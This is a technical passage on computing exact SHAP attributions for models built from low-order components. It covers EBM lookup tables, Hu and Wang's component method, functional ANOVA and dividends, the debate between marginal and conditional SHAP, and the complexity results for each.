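The simplest way to compute marginal SHAP is to run the baseline algorithm once for each row of a background sample, usually taken from the training data. With $B$ rows, this takes $B\sum_v 2^{|v|}$ evaluations per prediction. The suggested background size in the instructions for kernelshap, an R package for SHAP, is up to 500 rows. With 500 rows, the thirty-feature pairwise model would need 900,000 component evaluations per prediction.

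Most of these evaluations repeat earlier work, because the average of a main effect over the data is a single number that can be reused for every prediction. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses this to show that, with independent features, SHAP values for a GAM regression take polynomial time to compute whenever the averages of the components do. If a feature has a finite list of possible values, its component's average is a weighted sum over that list. If the feature is continuous, the average is an integral, which must be efficiently computable. Averaging over a finite background sample avoids the integral because the average is then a finite sum.

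A pairwise component needs three kinds of averages, and an EBM already stores what is required to compute them. Its attribute `term_features_` lists the features in each component, `term_scores_` holds the lookup tables, and `bin_weights_` records how much of the training sample falls in each cell. Let $T_{ab}$ be the score in cell $(a,b)$ of a pair's table and $W_{ab}$ the share of the sample in that cell. With $W_{a\cdot}$ and $W_{\cdot b}$ for the row and column totals of the shares, the averages are

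$$R_a=\sum_b W_{\cdot b}T_{ab},\qquad C_b=\sum_a W_{a\cdot}T_{ab},\qquad M=\sum_{a,b}W_{ab}T_{ab}.$$

The first feature's marginal SHAP value from this component is $\tfrac12(T_{ab}+R_a-C_b-M)$, and the second's is $\tfrac12(T_{ab}+C_b-R_a-M)$. Once the averages are computed, each prediction takes four lookups per pair, regardless of the size of the background sample. The averages take little extra storage. By default an EBM divides each feature in a pair into at most 64 bins, so a full table has 4,096 scores and needs 129 averages.

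The weights must come from the joint table. Suppose the score is 8 when two yes-or-no features are both "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each feature is "yes" in half the sample, and both are "yes" in 40% of it. For an input with two "yes" values, $T=8$, $R=C=4$ and $M=0.4\times8=3.2$, so each feature receives 2.4. If we treated the features as independent, $M$ would be 2 and each feature would wrongly receive 3.

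For a component with more features, we need a table of averages for each subset of those features. The tables grow quickly with the number of features, and three features with 64 bins each give 262,144 cells. Networks have no bins, so for a pairwise network we would either store the averages on a grid, which introduces a small error, or compute them for each new input value.

### What current software does

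The Python library SHAP has an AdditiveExplainer for models that contain only main effects. Its documentation leaves support for second- and third-order effects to future work and warns that the tool currently gives incorrect answers for models with those effects. The documentation adds that these answers do not sum correctly, so the check in step 5 would expose the errors.

In R, kernelshap has a similar function, `additive_shap()`, for linear models and several kinds of GAM. CRAN's description recommends it wherever possible because it is exponentially faster than the package's general methods. The function's source code (*additive shap*, 2024) checks the model's formula and stops with an error if any term has more than one feature, instead of returning a wrong answer.

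An example from ModelOriented, which hosts the package's website, models diamond prices with separate effects for weight and cut and an interaction between clarity and color. Because `additive_shap()` can't handle interactions, the example uses the package's permutation method, which treats the model as a black box. Computing SHAP values one component at a time would require two coalitions for weight, two for cut and four for the clarity-color pair.

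EBMs' built-in explanations are organized by component. The `eval_terms` function in InterpretML returns one score for each component, so a pair has a single joint score that is not divided between its two features. For SHAP values, InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* provides a wrapper around the SHAP library for black-box models. In its example, a background of 455 rows triggers a warning about slow run times and a suggestion to summarize the data with fewer rows. Using fewer rows saves time but changes the averages, and therefore the SHAP values. The stored tables would give the full averages with no extra computation per prediction.

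SHAP's PermutationExplainer also gives exact values for models with interactions of at most two features. It adds the features in one order and then in the reverse order, and one pass in each direction is enough. Mayer and Wüthrich show that this is also exact for a group of features with only pairwise interactions when other features interact at higher orders, provided that the two groups do not interact with each other. The method needs no list of components, but it evaluates the whole model at about $2p$ coalitions, each averaged over the background sample.

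### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have a reason to want exact SHAP values. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes a 30-day limit for sending an applicant the required notice of refusal. If a lender ranks the reasons for refusal by sampled SHAP values, two features with similar values can swap ranks between runs. Exact values give the same ranking every time for the same model, applicant and reference point.

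Nair and colleagues chose baseline SHAP because it needs only model evaluations and no estimated distributions. They also considered methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input and uses its coefficients as the explanation. In their view, such methods fail for refusals because a declined applicant can be far from the accepted reference point, and a local linear fit may not hold over that distance. Their paper and the later one by Hu and Wang both come from the corporate model risk group at the bank Wells Fargo, and Linwei Hu worked on both.

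The choice of reference point remains open. Common practice is to set the features to very favorable values, but Nair and colleagues consider percentiles such as the median more reasonable. If the reference were the nearest accepted point, applicants would learn the smallest change that would have led to approval. However, the boundary between acceptance and refusal is an estimate, and a different reference point for each applicant is harder to explain. Another option is to change only the features that the applicant can control. Once the reference point is known, the algorithm needs the same amount of computation for any of these choices.

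*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* takes a weighted average over several accepted reference points, which multiplies the computation by the number of points. It also groups related fields into blocks and gives each block a single Shapley value. Even an exact value for a block may not identify the reason to put in the notice. A large value for the revolving credit block could reflect heavy use of the available credit, a high balance or a low limit.

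A block's value generally differs from the sum of its features' SHAP values. Suppose features 3 and 4 in the five-feature example form a block. In the component $x_3x_4x_5$, the only players are then the block and feature 5. The block's value is $\tfrac12(6-1)+\tfrac12(12-2)=7.5$, whereas the separate SHAP values of features 3 and 4 sum to $47/6$, or about 7.83.

For models with only main effects and pairs, the two calculations agree. If both features of a pair belong to the same block, the block receives the pair's whole change either way. If they belong to different blocks, the game still has two players with the same coalition values. A lender with a GA2M can therefore add up feature-level SHAP values to get block values. If the model has larger interactions, the lender must run the algorithm with the blocks as players.

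### Hu and Wang's simulation

Hu and Wang tested the speed of the component method on synthetic models. The simplest has ten main effects and four pairs:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{10}x_j+x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8.$$

Their order-4 model adds $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and $x_5x_6x_7x_8$. The order-6 model also adds $\alpha\,x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$, with $\alpha$ equal to 0.5, 1 or 2. The speed tests use twenty-feature versions with ten more main effects.

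The experiment used 10,000 points with independent, normally distributed features and computed baseline SHAP for all of them. One reference point was the average of the data, close to 0 for every feature, and the other was the 97.5th percentile, close to 1.96. The comparison method was permutation sampling in Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, with 25 or 100 samples.

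The table gives the running times in seconds with the average as the reference point and $\alpha=0.5$:

| Method | 10 features, order 2 | 10 features, order 4 | 10 features, order 6 | 20 features, order 2 | 20 features, order 4 | 20 features, order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By component | 0.066 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Captum, 25 samples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
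| Captum, 100 samples | 2.35 | 2.18 | 2.34 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 5.01 |

At interaction order 6, doubling the number of features raised the component method's time by only 8%, while Captum's more than doubled. Ten new main effects add only 20 component evaluations, from 132 to 152. Captum has to step through every feature in each sampled ordering, so it needs about twice as many evaluations of the whole model. Raising the interaction order hardly changed Captum's time but increased the component method's several times over. With ten features at order 6, the component method was only slightly faster than Captum with 25 samples.

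The sampled values also contained errors. For the order-2 model, Hu and Wang derive the error exactly. In any order of the features, feature 1's marginal contribution is $(x_1-z_1)(1+x_2)$ if feature 2 comes earlier and $(x_1-z_1)(1+z_2)$ if it comes later. Both cases are equally likely, so the standard deviation for one order is half the gap between them. Averaging over $m$ orders gives a standard error of

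$$\frac{|(x_1-z_1)(x_2-z_2)|}{\sqrt{4m}}.$$

Under the simulation's normal distribution, the root-mean-square of this error over all points is $(1+z^2)/\sqrt{4m}$ when both features have the reference value $z$. With 25 samples, it is 0.10 for the average reference point and 0.48 for the percentile one. With 100 samples, the errors halve to 0.05 and 0.24. The paper's plots also show larger errors at the percentile reference point and for stronger high-order interactions. Features with only a main effect have no error because their marginal contribution is the same in every order.

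One plot could make Captum look more accurate than it is. With 25 samples, Captum recovered the values of features 5 and 6 in the order-2 model almost perfectly. Hu and Wang attribute this to luck, since the error disappears when each feature happens to come before the other equally often. A different random seed made the estimates worse.

The simulation favors the component method in some respects. Hu and Wang used the true models, so they already had the exact components, and they acknowledge that obtaining a decomposition can be difficult in practice. The models are also sparse. The twenty-feature order-2 model has 4 of the 190 possible pairs and needs 56 component evaluations, whereas a model with all 190 would need 800.

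Both sides of the comparison could be faster. The authors did not use high-performance computing tools and describe their times as a baseline, so how the times grow is more informative than their exact ratios. At order 2, plain sampling is also a weak method to compare against. One pass through the features and back would have given exact values from about 40 evaluations of the twenty-feature model, and Hu and Wang's own formula for models of known order took 0.078 seconds, slightly less than the component method.

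## Sharing each interaction equally among its features

The component method evaluates each component on $2^{|v|}$ coalitions. Marginal SHAP needs only one evaluation per component if the features are independent and the components are those of the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. One evaluation is enough because each feature in a component receives an equal share of the component's value at the input. Hu and Wang derive this result as a corollary of the additive property.

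### Functional ANOVA with independent features

Functional ANOVA builds its components from averages, starting with the smallest. The constant is the model's average output. A main effect is the change in that average once we know the feature's value. A pairwise interaction is whatever the average given both features contains beyond the constant and the two main effects:

$$f_\emptyset=\mathbb{E}[f(X)],\qquad f_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i]-f_\emptyset,$$

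$$f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i,X_j=x_j]-f_i(x_i)-f_j(x_j)-f_\emptyset.$$

Continuing in this way and substituting the earlier lines into the later ones gives an alternating sum for every subset $v$:

$$f_v(x_v)=\sum_{u\subseteq v}(-1)^{|v|-|u|}\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_u=x_u].$$

With independent features, each component averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever values the others have. To see this for feature $j$, pair each term that includes $j$ with the term for the same subset without it. After averaging over $X_j$, the two terms have the same magnitude and opposite signs, so they cancel.

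It follows that every component except the constant has mean zero. The product of any two components also averages to zero (they are orthogonal), because one uses a feature that the other lacks, and averaging over that feature first gives zero.

The zero averages also make the decomposition unique. Take any decomposition that has them, and average the model over all features outside a set $u$. Every component that uses one of those features vanishes, which leaves

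$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_u=x_u]=\sum_{v\subseteq u}f_v(x_v).$$

The empty set determines the constant, the single features then determine the main effects, and so on up to the largest component.

Hu and Wang require each component to be orthogonal to the components on its subsets, which is slightly too weak. Suppose the model is $x_1$, with mean zero, and we label all of it an interaction between features 1 and 2. The other components are zero, so they are orthogonal to everything and the constraint holds. Yet an equal split would give half of $x_1$ to feature 2, which the model does not use. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) states the usual constraint, which requires each component to be orthogonal to every function of only some of its features. This rules out the example because $x_1$ is a function of feature 1 alone and is not orthogonal to itself.

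### Why the shares are equal

Marginal SHAP removes features from a component by averaging over them. If even one feature of $v$ is missing, the average of $f_v$ is zero. The component is therefore worth nothing until all its features are present, when it is worth $f_v(x_v)$. In any order, the last member of $v$ to arrive receives the whole amount. Each member comes last in a fraction $1/|v|$ of the orders, so by the additive property

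$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{v:\,i\in v}\frac{f_v(x_v)}{|v|}.$$

This is Hu and Wang's Corollary 1. For the thirty-feature model with every main effect and pairwise interaction, it reduces the number of component evaluations from 1,800 to 465. It also requires no background sample at prediction time, because the components already include the averages.

As an example, take $x_1x_2$ with independent features that both have mean 1. Its functional ANOVA decomposition is

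$$x_1x_2=1+(x_1-1)+(x_2-1)+(x_1-1)(x_2-1).$$

At the input $(3,2)$ the four terms are 1, 2, 1 and 2. Feature 1 receives $2+\tfrac12\cdot2=3$ and feature 2 receives $1+\tfrac12\cdot2=2$. The direct formula for a product, $\tfrac12(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2)$, also gives 3 for feature 1. The centring is necessary because halving the original product would give each feature 3, and the shares would sum to 6 instead of $6-1=5$.

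Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, obtain the same rule directly from the coalition weights. With three features, the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 give

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13f_1+\tfrac16(f_1+f_{12})+\tfrac16(f_1+f_{13})+\tfrac13(f_1+f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{123}),$$

which simplifies to $f_1+\tfrac12(f_{12}+f_{13})+\tfrac13f_{123}$.

### Dividends

The argument about the last arrival uses only one fact about a component, that it is worth nothing until it is complete. We can write any game as a sum of pieces with this property. The economist John Harsanyi introduced them in 1963, and game theorists call them dividends. The dividend $d(S)$ is the part of a coalition's value $w(S)$ that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for:

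$$d(S)=w(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}d(T)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}w(T).$$

Each dividend is an amount that $S$ earns once all its members are present, so the Shapley value divides it equally among them:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S:\,i\in S}\frac{d(S)}{|S|}.$$

The component $x_3x_4x_5$, with the input and reference point used earlier, has these dividends:

| Features present | none | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
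|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Dividend | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Feature 3 receives $1+\tfrac12(2+1)+\tfrac13\cdot2=19/6$ and feature 4 receives $2+\tfrac12(2+2)+\tfrac13\cdot2=14/3$, the same values as before.

None of this requires independent features or a particular removal rule. In a revision dated August 2026, Herren and colleagues added a footnote distinguishing the dividend formula, which always holds, from its interpretation as functional ANOVA, which assumes independence. Earlier versions of their paper did not make this distinction.

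A game with $p$ players has $2^p$ dividends, so the formula saves no computation unless most of them are zero. Hu and Wang's two assumptions ensure that many are. By additivity, the model's dividends are the sums of its components' dividends. By the dummy assumption, adding a feature outside $v$ never changes the value of $f_v$, so the terms of the alternating sum cancel for any coalition that contains such a feature. A coalition can therefore have a non-zero dividend only if some component uses all of the coalition's features, and a model of order $K$ has no non-zero dividends for coalitions larger than $K$.

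### The right components for dependent features

Under the baseline, marginal and conditional removal rules, the value of a coalition $S$ depends on the input only through $x_S$, and so does its dividend. The dividends sum to the value of the full coalition, $f(x)$, so they are the components of a functional decomposition, as Fumagalli and colleagues show for all three rules. Each rule has its own decomposition, and splitting each component equally among its features gives that rule's SHAP values.

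For baseline SHAP, the decomposition is anchored at the reference point $z$, so each non-constant component is zero whenever any of its features has its reference value. The calculation does not use the feature distribution, so dependence between features does not affect the SHAP values.

For marginal SHAP, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, found the constraint that identifies the components. For every non-empty set $S$ of features,

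$$\sum_{T:\,T\cap S\neq\emptyset}\int f_T(x_T)\,p_S(x_S)\,dx_S=0,$$

where $p_S$ is the joint density of the features in $S$. In words, take all the components that use at least one feature in $S$ and average their sum over those features. The result must be zero, although the individual components may have non-zero averages. Averaging the model over $S$ then leaves exactly the components that do not use $S$. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright proved that one and only one decomposition meets this constraint, whether or not the features are independent. Its components are the dividends of marginal SHAP.

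Let the two features in $x_1x_2$ have means of 1 as before, but a covariance of 0.5. The components are now

$$f_\emptyset=1.5,\qquad f_1=(x_1-1)-0.5,\qquad f_2=(x_2-1)-0.5,$$

$$f_{12}=(x_1-1)(x_2-1)+0.5.$$

At $(3,2)$ the components equal 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The marginal SHAP values are $1.5+1.25=2.75$ and $0.5+1.25=1.75$. They sum to 4.5, the difference between the prediction of 6 and the average prediction of 1.5. The covariance formula for products also gives 2.75 for the first feature.

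For marginal SHAP, the equal split still holds when the features are dependent, provided it uses the components of Hiabu and colleagues instead of the orthogonal ones. Hu and Wang's remark that no such simple solution exists for dependent features is therefore too pessimistic in this case.

We can compute these components one piece of the model at a time, as with the SHAP values. For the sum of one tree that uses features 1 and 2 and another that uses features 3, 4 and 5, Hiabu and colleagues count $3+7=10$ averages instead of 31.

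### Choosing a decomposition chooses a removal rule

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) generalized this link between removal rules and decompositions. It established a one-to-one correspondence between decompositions of $f$ and value functions that equal $f(x)$ for the full coalition and depend only on $x_S$ for each coalition $S$. The dividends of a value function are the components of the corresponding decomposition, and the value of a coalition is the sum of the components that use only its members.

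The component method works with any decomposition because it applies a fixed removal rule to each component. An equal split skips that step, so the decomposition itself determines the removal rule. For example, $2x_1+x_1x_2$ equals 12 at the input $(3,2)$. Splitting its two terms equally among their features gives feature 1 a share of $6+3=9$ and feature 2 a share of 3, while splitting the merged form $x_1(x_2+2)$ gives each feature 6. Both results are valid baseline SHAP values, but for different reference points, because the first decomposition is anchored at $(0,0)$ and the second at $(0,-2)$.

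Bordt and von Luxburg also define $n$-Shapley values, which assign amounts to all groups of up to $n$ features. With $n=1$ they are ordinary SHAP values, and with $n=p$ they are the full set of components. For values of $n$ in between, they divide interactions of more than $n$ features among the smaller groups. For example, if a three-feature interaction is worth 6 and there are no other effects, each feature receives 2 when $n=1$. When $n=2$, each of the three pairs receives 3 and each feature receives −1, which also sums to 6. When $n=3$, the group of three receives all 6. If a model has order $n$, its $n$-Shapley values under the marginal rule are exactly its components, even with dependent features.

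They then used the components to measure how much interaction ordinary classifiers contain. Their measure is an average order, in which each component counts in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\sum_S|S|\,|f_S(X_S)|}{\mathbb{E}\sum_S|f_S(X_S)|}.$$

They compared a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a $k$-nearest-neighbours classifier on four small tabular datasets. The GAM was fairly competitive, although a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. The nearest-neighbours classifier had very high-order interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM, so a trained model can contain large interactions that do not improve its accuracy. Therefore, the fact that a low-order model would fit the data well is no evidence that the model in use has low order.

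Interactions among many features are also hard to measure. In a test with ten features, Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the components of artificial checkerboard functions from samples of between 100 and one million points. They could estimate a three-feature interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-feature interaction, but estimating it precisely would have required a prohibitive number of samples. Small samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

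### Functional ANOVA with dependent features

Functional ANOVA also extends to dependent features. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) credits the extension to Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007. Stone and Hooker's version still requires each component to be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of its features, but measures orthogonality under the actual joint distribution. Components on overlapping sets, such as $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, no longer have to be orthogonal. The alternating sum of conditional expectations no longer gives the components, so for a long time computing them meant solving a constrained optimization problem.

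Two papers from 2026 give explicit constructions. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues construct functions of categorical features that satisfy the orthogonality requirement, and find their coefficients by solving a linear system with one unknown for each combination of categories. An exact solution is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* does the same for continuous features on a bounded range, provided the joint density is bounded and stays above some positive minimum. There are then infinitely many functions, so in practice one keeps a finite number and estimates their coefficients by least squares.

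Both papers define Shapley values by splitting the resulting components equally. With dependent features, these generally differ from both marginal and conditional SHAP. For example, take $x_1x_2$ with normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The orthogonal main effects work out to $0.4(x_i^2-1)$. At the input $(2,1)$ they equal 1.2 and 0, which leaves 0.3 for the interaction after subtracting the constant of 0.5. The attributions are:

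| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Equal split of generalized functional ANOVA | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.5 |

Because the features are positively correlated, a large value of feature 1 raises the expected product before we know feature 2. Conditional SHAP values fully include this effect, marginal SHAP values exclude it, and the ANOVA-based values lie between the two in this example.

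When the decomposition is unique, the ANOVA-based values, like marginal SHAP values, are zero for any feature that the model ignores, whereas conditional SHAP can give such a feature credit. The value function behind the ANOVA-based values satisfies both of Hu and Wang's assumptions. The orthogonality requirement for a component involves only the joint distribution of that component's features, so we can decompose each piece of a low-order model separately and add the results. For a model with only main effects, the ANOVA-based values equal the marginal SHAP values even if the features are dependent.

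Uniqueness fails when some combinations of categories never occur. If two yes-or-no features are always equal, a signal can be attributed to either of them. The categorical method chooses by adding functions in a fixed order and skipping any that are redundant on the data. In one test, the model was the sign of $x_1-x_2+0.5x_3$, and feature 3 always equalled feature 2. The method selected no function that involved feature 3, so feature 3 received zero attribution even though the model uses it. If feature 3 had come before feature 2 in the order, the method would have treated feature 2 as redundant instead.

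With independent features, the ANOVA-based values should equal marginal SHAP exactly. Ferrere and colleagues checked this against KernelSHAP on two datasets that contain every combination of categories equally often. Most differences were small, but the largest mean squared difference for one feature and class was about 0.044, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.21. These gaps probably come from error in KernelSHAP, which used only 200 background rows. The full decomposition took 0.5 seconds for 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for 12,960.

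Low-order components can capture much more of some models than others. Main effects alone reproduced almost all the variance of a classifier for poisonous mushrooms, but only 0.3% for a transformer that classified poker hands, where the value of a card depends on the others. In the continuous study, main effects and pairs reproduced between 85% and 100% of the variance of models trained on six common datasets. Some of the shortfall came from the estimator. On California housing data, it reproduced 94% of the variance of a neural additive model, but should have reproduced all of it because the model has only main effects.

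### Sharing out the variance

The equal split also applies to a model's variance across all inputs. With independent features, the components are orthogonal, so their variances $\sigma_v^2$ sum to the variance of the model. In 2014 Art Owen defined a coalition's value as the variance that its features explain. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) gives the result: each interaction's variance divides equally among its features, so feature $i$ receives

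$$\sum_{v:\,i\in v}\frac{\sigma_v^2}{|v|}.$$

These quantities, known as Shapley effects, measure a feature's importance to the model overall rather than to a single prediction. When features are dependent, the component variances no longer add up in this way. Owen and Prieur's *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) keeps explained variance as the coalition's value and applies Shapley's rule to it directly, so the shares still sum to the model's variance.

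### Whether SHAP adds anything to the components

The components already describe the model completely, so adding them up into one number per feature only loses information. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that different functions can have the same SHAP values, and that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

The model $f=x_1+2x_1x_2$, with independent features that have mean zero, shows how misleading this can be. Both terms are already functional ANOVA components, so

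$$\phi_1=x_1+\tfrac12\cdot2x_1x_2=x_1(1+x_2).$$

At $x_2=-1$, the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero for every $x_1$. But the model there is $x_1-2x_1=-x_1$, so the prediction falls by one for each unit increase in $x_1$. At $x_2=-0.75$ and $x_1=2$, the SHAP value is $+0.5$, although increasing $x_1$ would still lower the prediction. If both features have variance 1, the Shapley effect of feature 1 is $1+\tfrac12\cdot4=3$ out of a total of 5, so feature 1 is the more important of the two overall, despite its zero SHAP value at $x_2=-1$.

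Hiabu and colleagues give a similar example with correlated features. For $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, with standardized features and a correlation of 0.3, feature 1 has a marginal SHAP value of zero at $(1,-0.7)$ because its main effect of 0.4 cancels its half of the interaction, which is −0.4. They conclude that when features are correlated, a local explanation must specify all the interactions to be meaningful. The previous example shows that the cancellation can also occur without correlation. The components do not solve every problem with correlated features, since they rely on the same averages as marginal SHAP and therefore on the same unrealistic combinations of values.

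Components also have uses that SHAP values lack. In a model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that whether it was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. They also used components to remove a feature from a trained model. In a simulation, men worked an average of 40 hours a week and women 30. Pay was one unit per hour, plus 20 for men. The model's median predicted pay gap was 29.79, and retraining without the sex feature left it unchanged because hours worked still indicated sex. Deleting every component that involved sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains. This interpretation depends on the causal structure, which was known in the simulation but is rarely known in practice.

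SHAP is useful because it gives a short explanation, with one value per feature. A thirty-feature model with every pair has 465 components, while a notice explaining a refused loan has room for only a few reasons. Ranking the features requires a rule for dividing the interactions among them, and an equal split is a natural choice when an interaction contributes nothing until all its features are present. Once the components are available, computing the SHAP values takes only a few additions.

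A report can also show each feature's SHAP value together with the effects that make it up. Bordt and von Luxburg draw the value as a bar, with separate segments for the feature's main effect and its shares of the interactions of each order. The segments add up to the SHAP value only if the components are the dividends of the removal rule that produced it. In the five-feature example, with every feature equal to 1 at the reference point, feature 1 has a baseline SHAP value of 7. The anchored components divide this into 6 from its main effect and 1 from its half of the interaction with feature 2.

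## Where the property or its speed is lost

The component method can fail in three ways. Some rules for removing features violate the dummy assumption, so a component's game also involves features outside that component. Transforming the model's output can mean that it is no longer a sum of low-order components. Finally, a component can be hard to average even if it uses only one feature.

### Conditional SHAP credits unused features

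Consider the model $f=x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal features with correlation $\rho$. The model never uses $x_2$. But if we know only $x_2$, the expected value of $x_1$ is $\rho x_2$, so the coalition values under conditional SHAP are

$$c(\emptyset)=0,\qquad c(\{1\})=x_1,\qquad c(\{2\})=\rho x_2,\qquad c(\{1,2\})=x_1.$$

Averaging feature 2's marginal contributions over the two orders gives

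$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(\rho x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\frac{\rho x_2}{2},$$

which leaves $x_1-\rho x_2/2$ for feature 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1,2)$, the unused feature receives 0.8 and the feature that determines the prediction receives 0.2.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ with the same features:

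$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2).$$

The component $\beta_1x_1$ contributes $\beta_1x_1-\rho\beta_1x_2/2$ to this total, and the component $\beta_2x_2$ contributes $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. The components' SHAP values still add up to the total, as the additivity assumption requires. But Hu and Wang's formula counts only the components that contain feature 1, so it would miss the second contribution. To include it, we would have to treat all $p$ features as players in every component's game.

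This does not violate Shapley's own dummy axiom, which, as Rozenfeld points out, applies to the game and not to the model.

An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how far off the small games can be. The model is $x_1+x_2^2$, and the data contain the rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ equally often and the row $(5,5)$ very rarely. If we explain the prediction of 30 at $(5,5)$ by playing each component's game with only its own feature, feature 1 receives $5-1=4$ and feature 2 receives $25-2.5=22.5$. In the full game, each receives 13.25, because a value of 5 for either feature identifies the row and so raises the expected prediction to 30.

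*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) observes that the conditional game can shrink only under extra assumptions about the joint distribution. If the features form independent blocks, for example, a component's game needs only the features in the blocks it touches. With thirty features in ten blocks of three, the game for a pair of features has 8 coalitions if both are in the same block and 64 if they are in different blocks.

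### One feature can be enough to make the problem hard

Without such assumptions, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist, even for a very simple model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) studies a model that outputs the value of one yes-or-no feature. It assumes a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features depend on this one but are independent of each other once its value is known. The paper proves that deciding whether the feature's conditional SHAP value exceeds a given threshold is still NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Any single coalition value is easy to compute under naive Bayes, so the difficulty comes from combining exponentially many of them.

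Computing SHAP values is also hard when a dataset is used as the distribution. The value of a single coalition can be computed in one pass through the data, as the average prediction over the rows that match the input on the present features. But Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the SHAP values is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP), again for models that depend on one feature.

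Changing only the removal rule can make exact SHAP values hard to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared all three rules for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Baseline and marginal SHAP take polynomial time whether the features are independent, distributed as in a dataset, or generated by a hidden Markov model, in which the features depend on a sequence of unobserved states. Conditional SHAP takes polynomial time for independent features, but is NP-hard for a dataset's distribution and #P-hard for a hidden Markov model.

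*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact method for linear models with normally distributed features. It takes time proportional to $p^32^p$, but most of that time is spent computing two matrices that do not depend on the input and so need computing only once. Each explanation then takes a few matrix multiplications. This is practical for perhaps 20 features. For more, one can approximate the matrices by sampling feature orders.

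### The dispute over conditional and marginal SHAP

Speed would be a poor reason to choose marginal SHAP if it answered the wrong question. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers someone feeds into the model. We can change one of those numbers without changing the others, however the characteristics are related in the world. The removed inputs should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, as the marginal rule requires. Rozenfeld adds that, with two features, conditional SHAP equals the average of two causal attributions, one assuming that feature 1 causes feature 2 and the other assuming the reverse. In his view, conditional SHAP mistakes correlation for causation.

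Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional SHAP could suggest in a fairness audit that a model uses a feature it ignores. They also show that the values can be unstable. If each of an input's feature values occurs only once in the dataset, every non-empty coalition matches only that input's row, so all features receive equal shares whatever the model does. In their test, a linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten received identical attributions. Smoothing the data reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on the amount of smoothing.

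The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld, who favors the marginal rule, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's license. A model has no training data for such cases, so its output may be arbitrary.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the consequences on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden yes-or-no value. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. An outlier detector identified these rows perfectly, and a correct explanation would give those five features the largest attributions. Marginal SHAP failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. The setup suits conditional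 SHAP because these rows are outliers only because they break a correlation, but outlier detectors are often used to find broken correlations.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person's income exceeds \$50,000, then adjusted it to penalize dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal SHAP gave sex an overall importance of zero in the adjusted version, while conditional SHAP explained both versions similarly. Frye and colleagues consider the zero misleading because the predictions have hardly changed. But one could defend it on the grounds that the adjusted network no longer responds to sex as an input. Both methods are correct here, but marginal SHAP measures whether the model uses the input, while conditional SHAP measures whether its predictions still carry information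 about sex.

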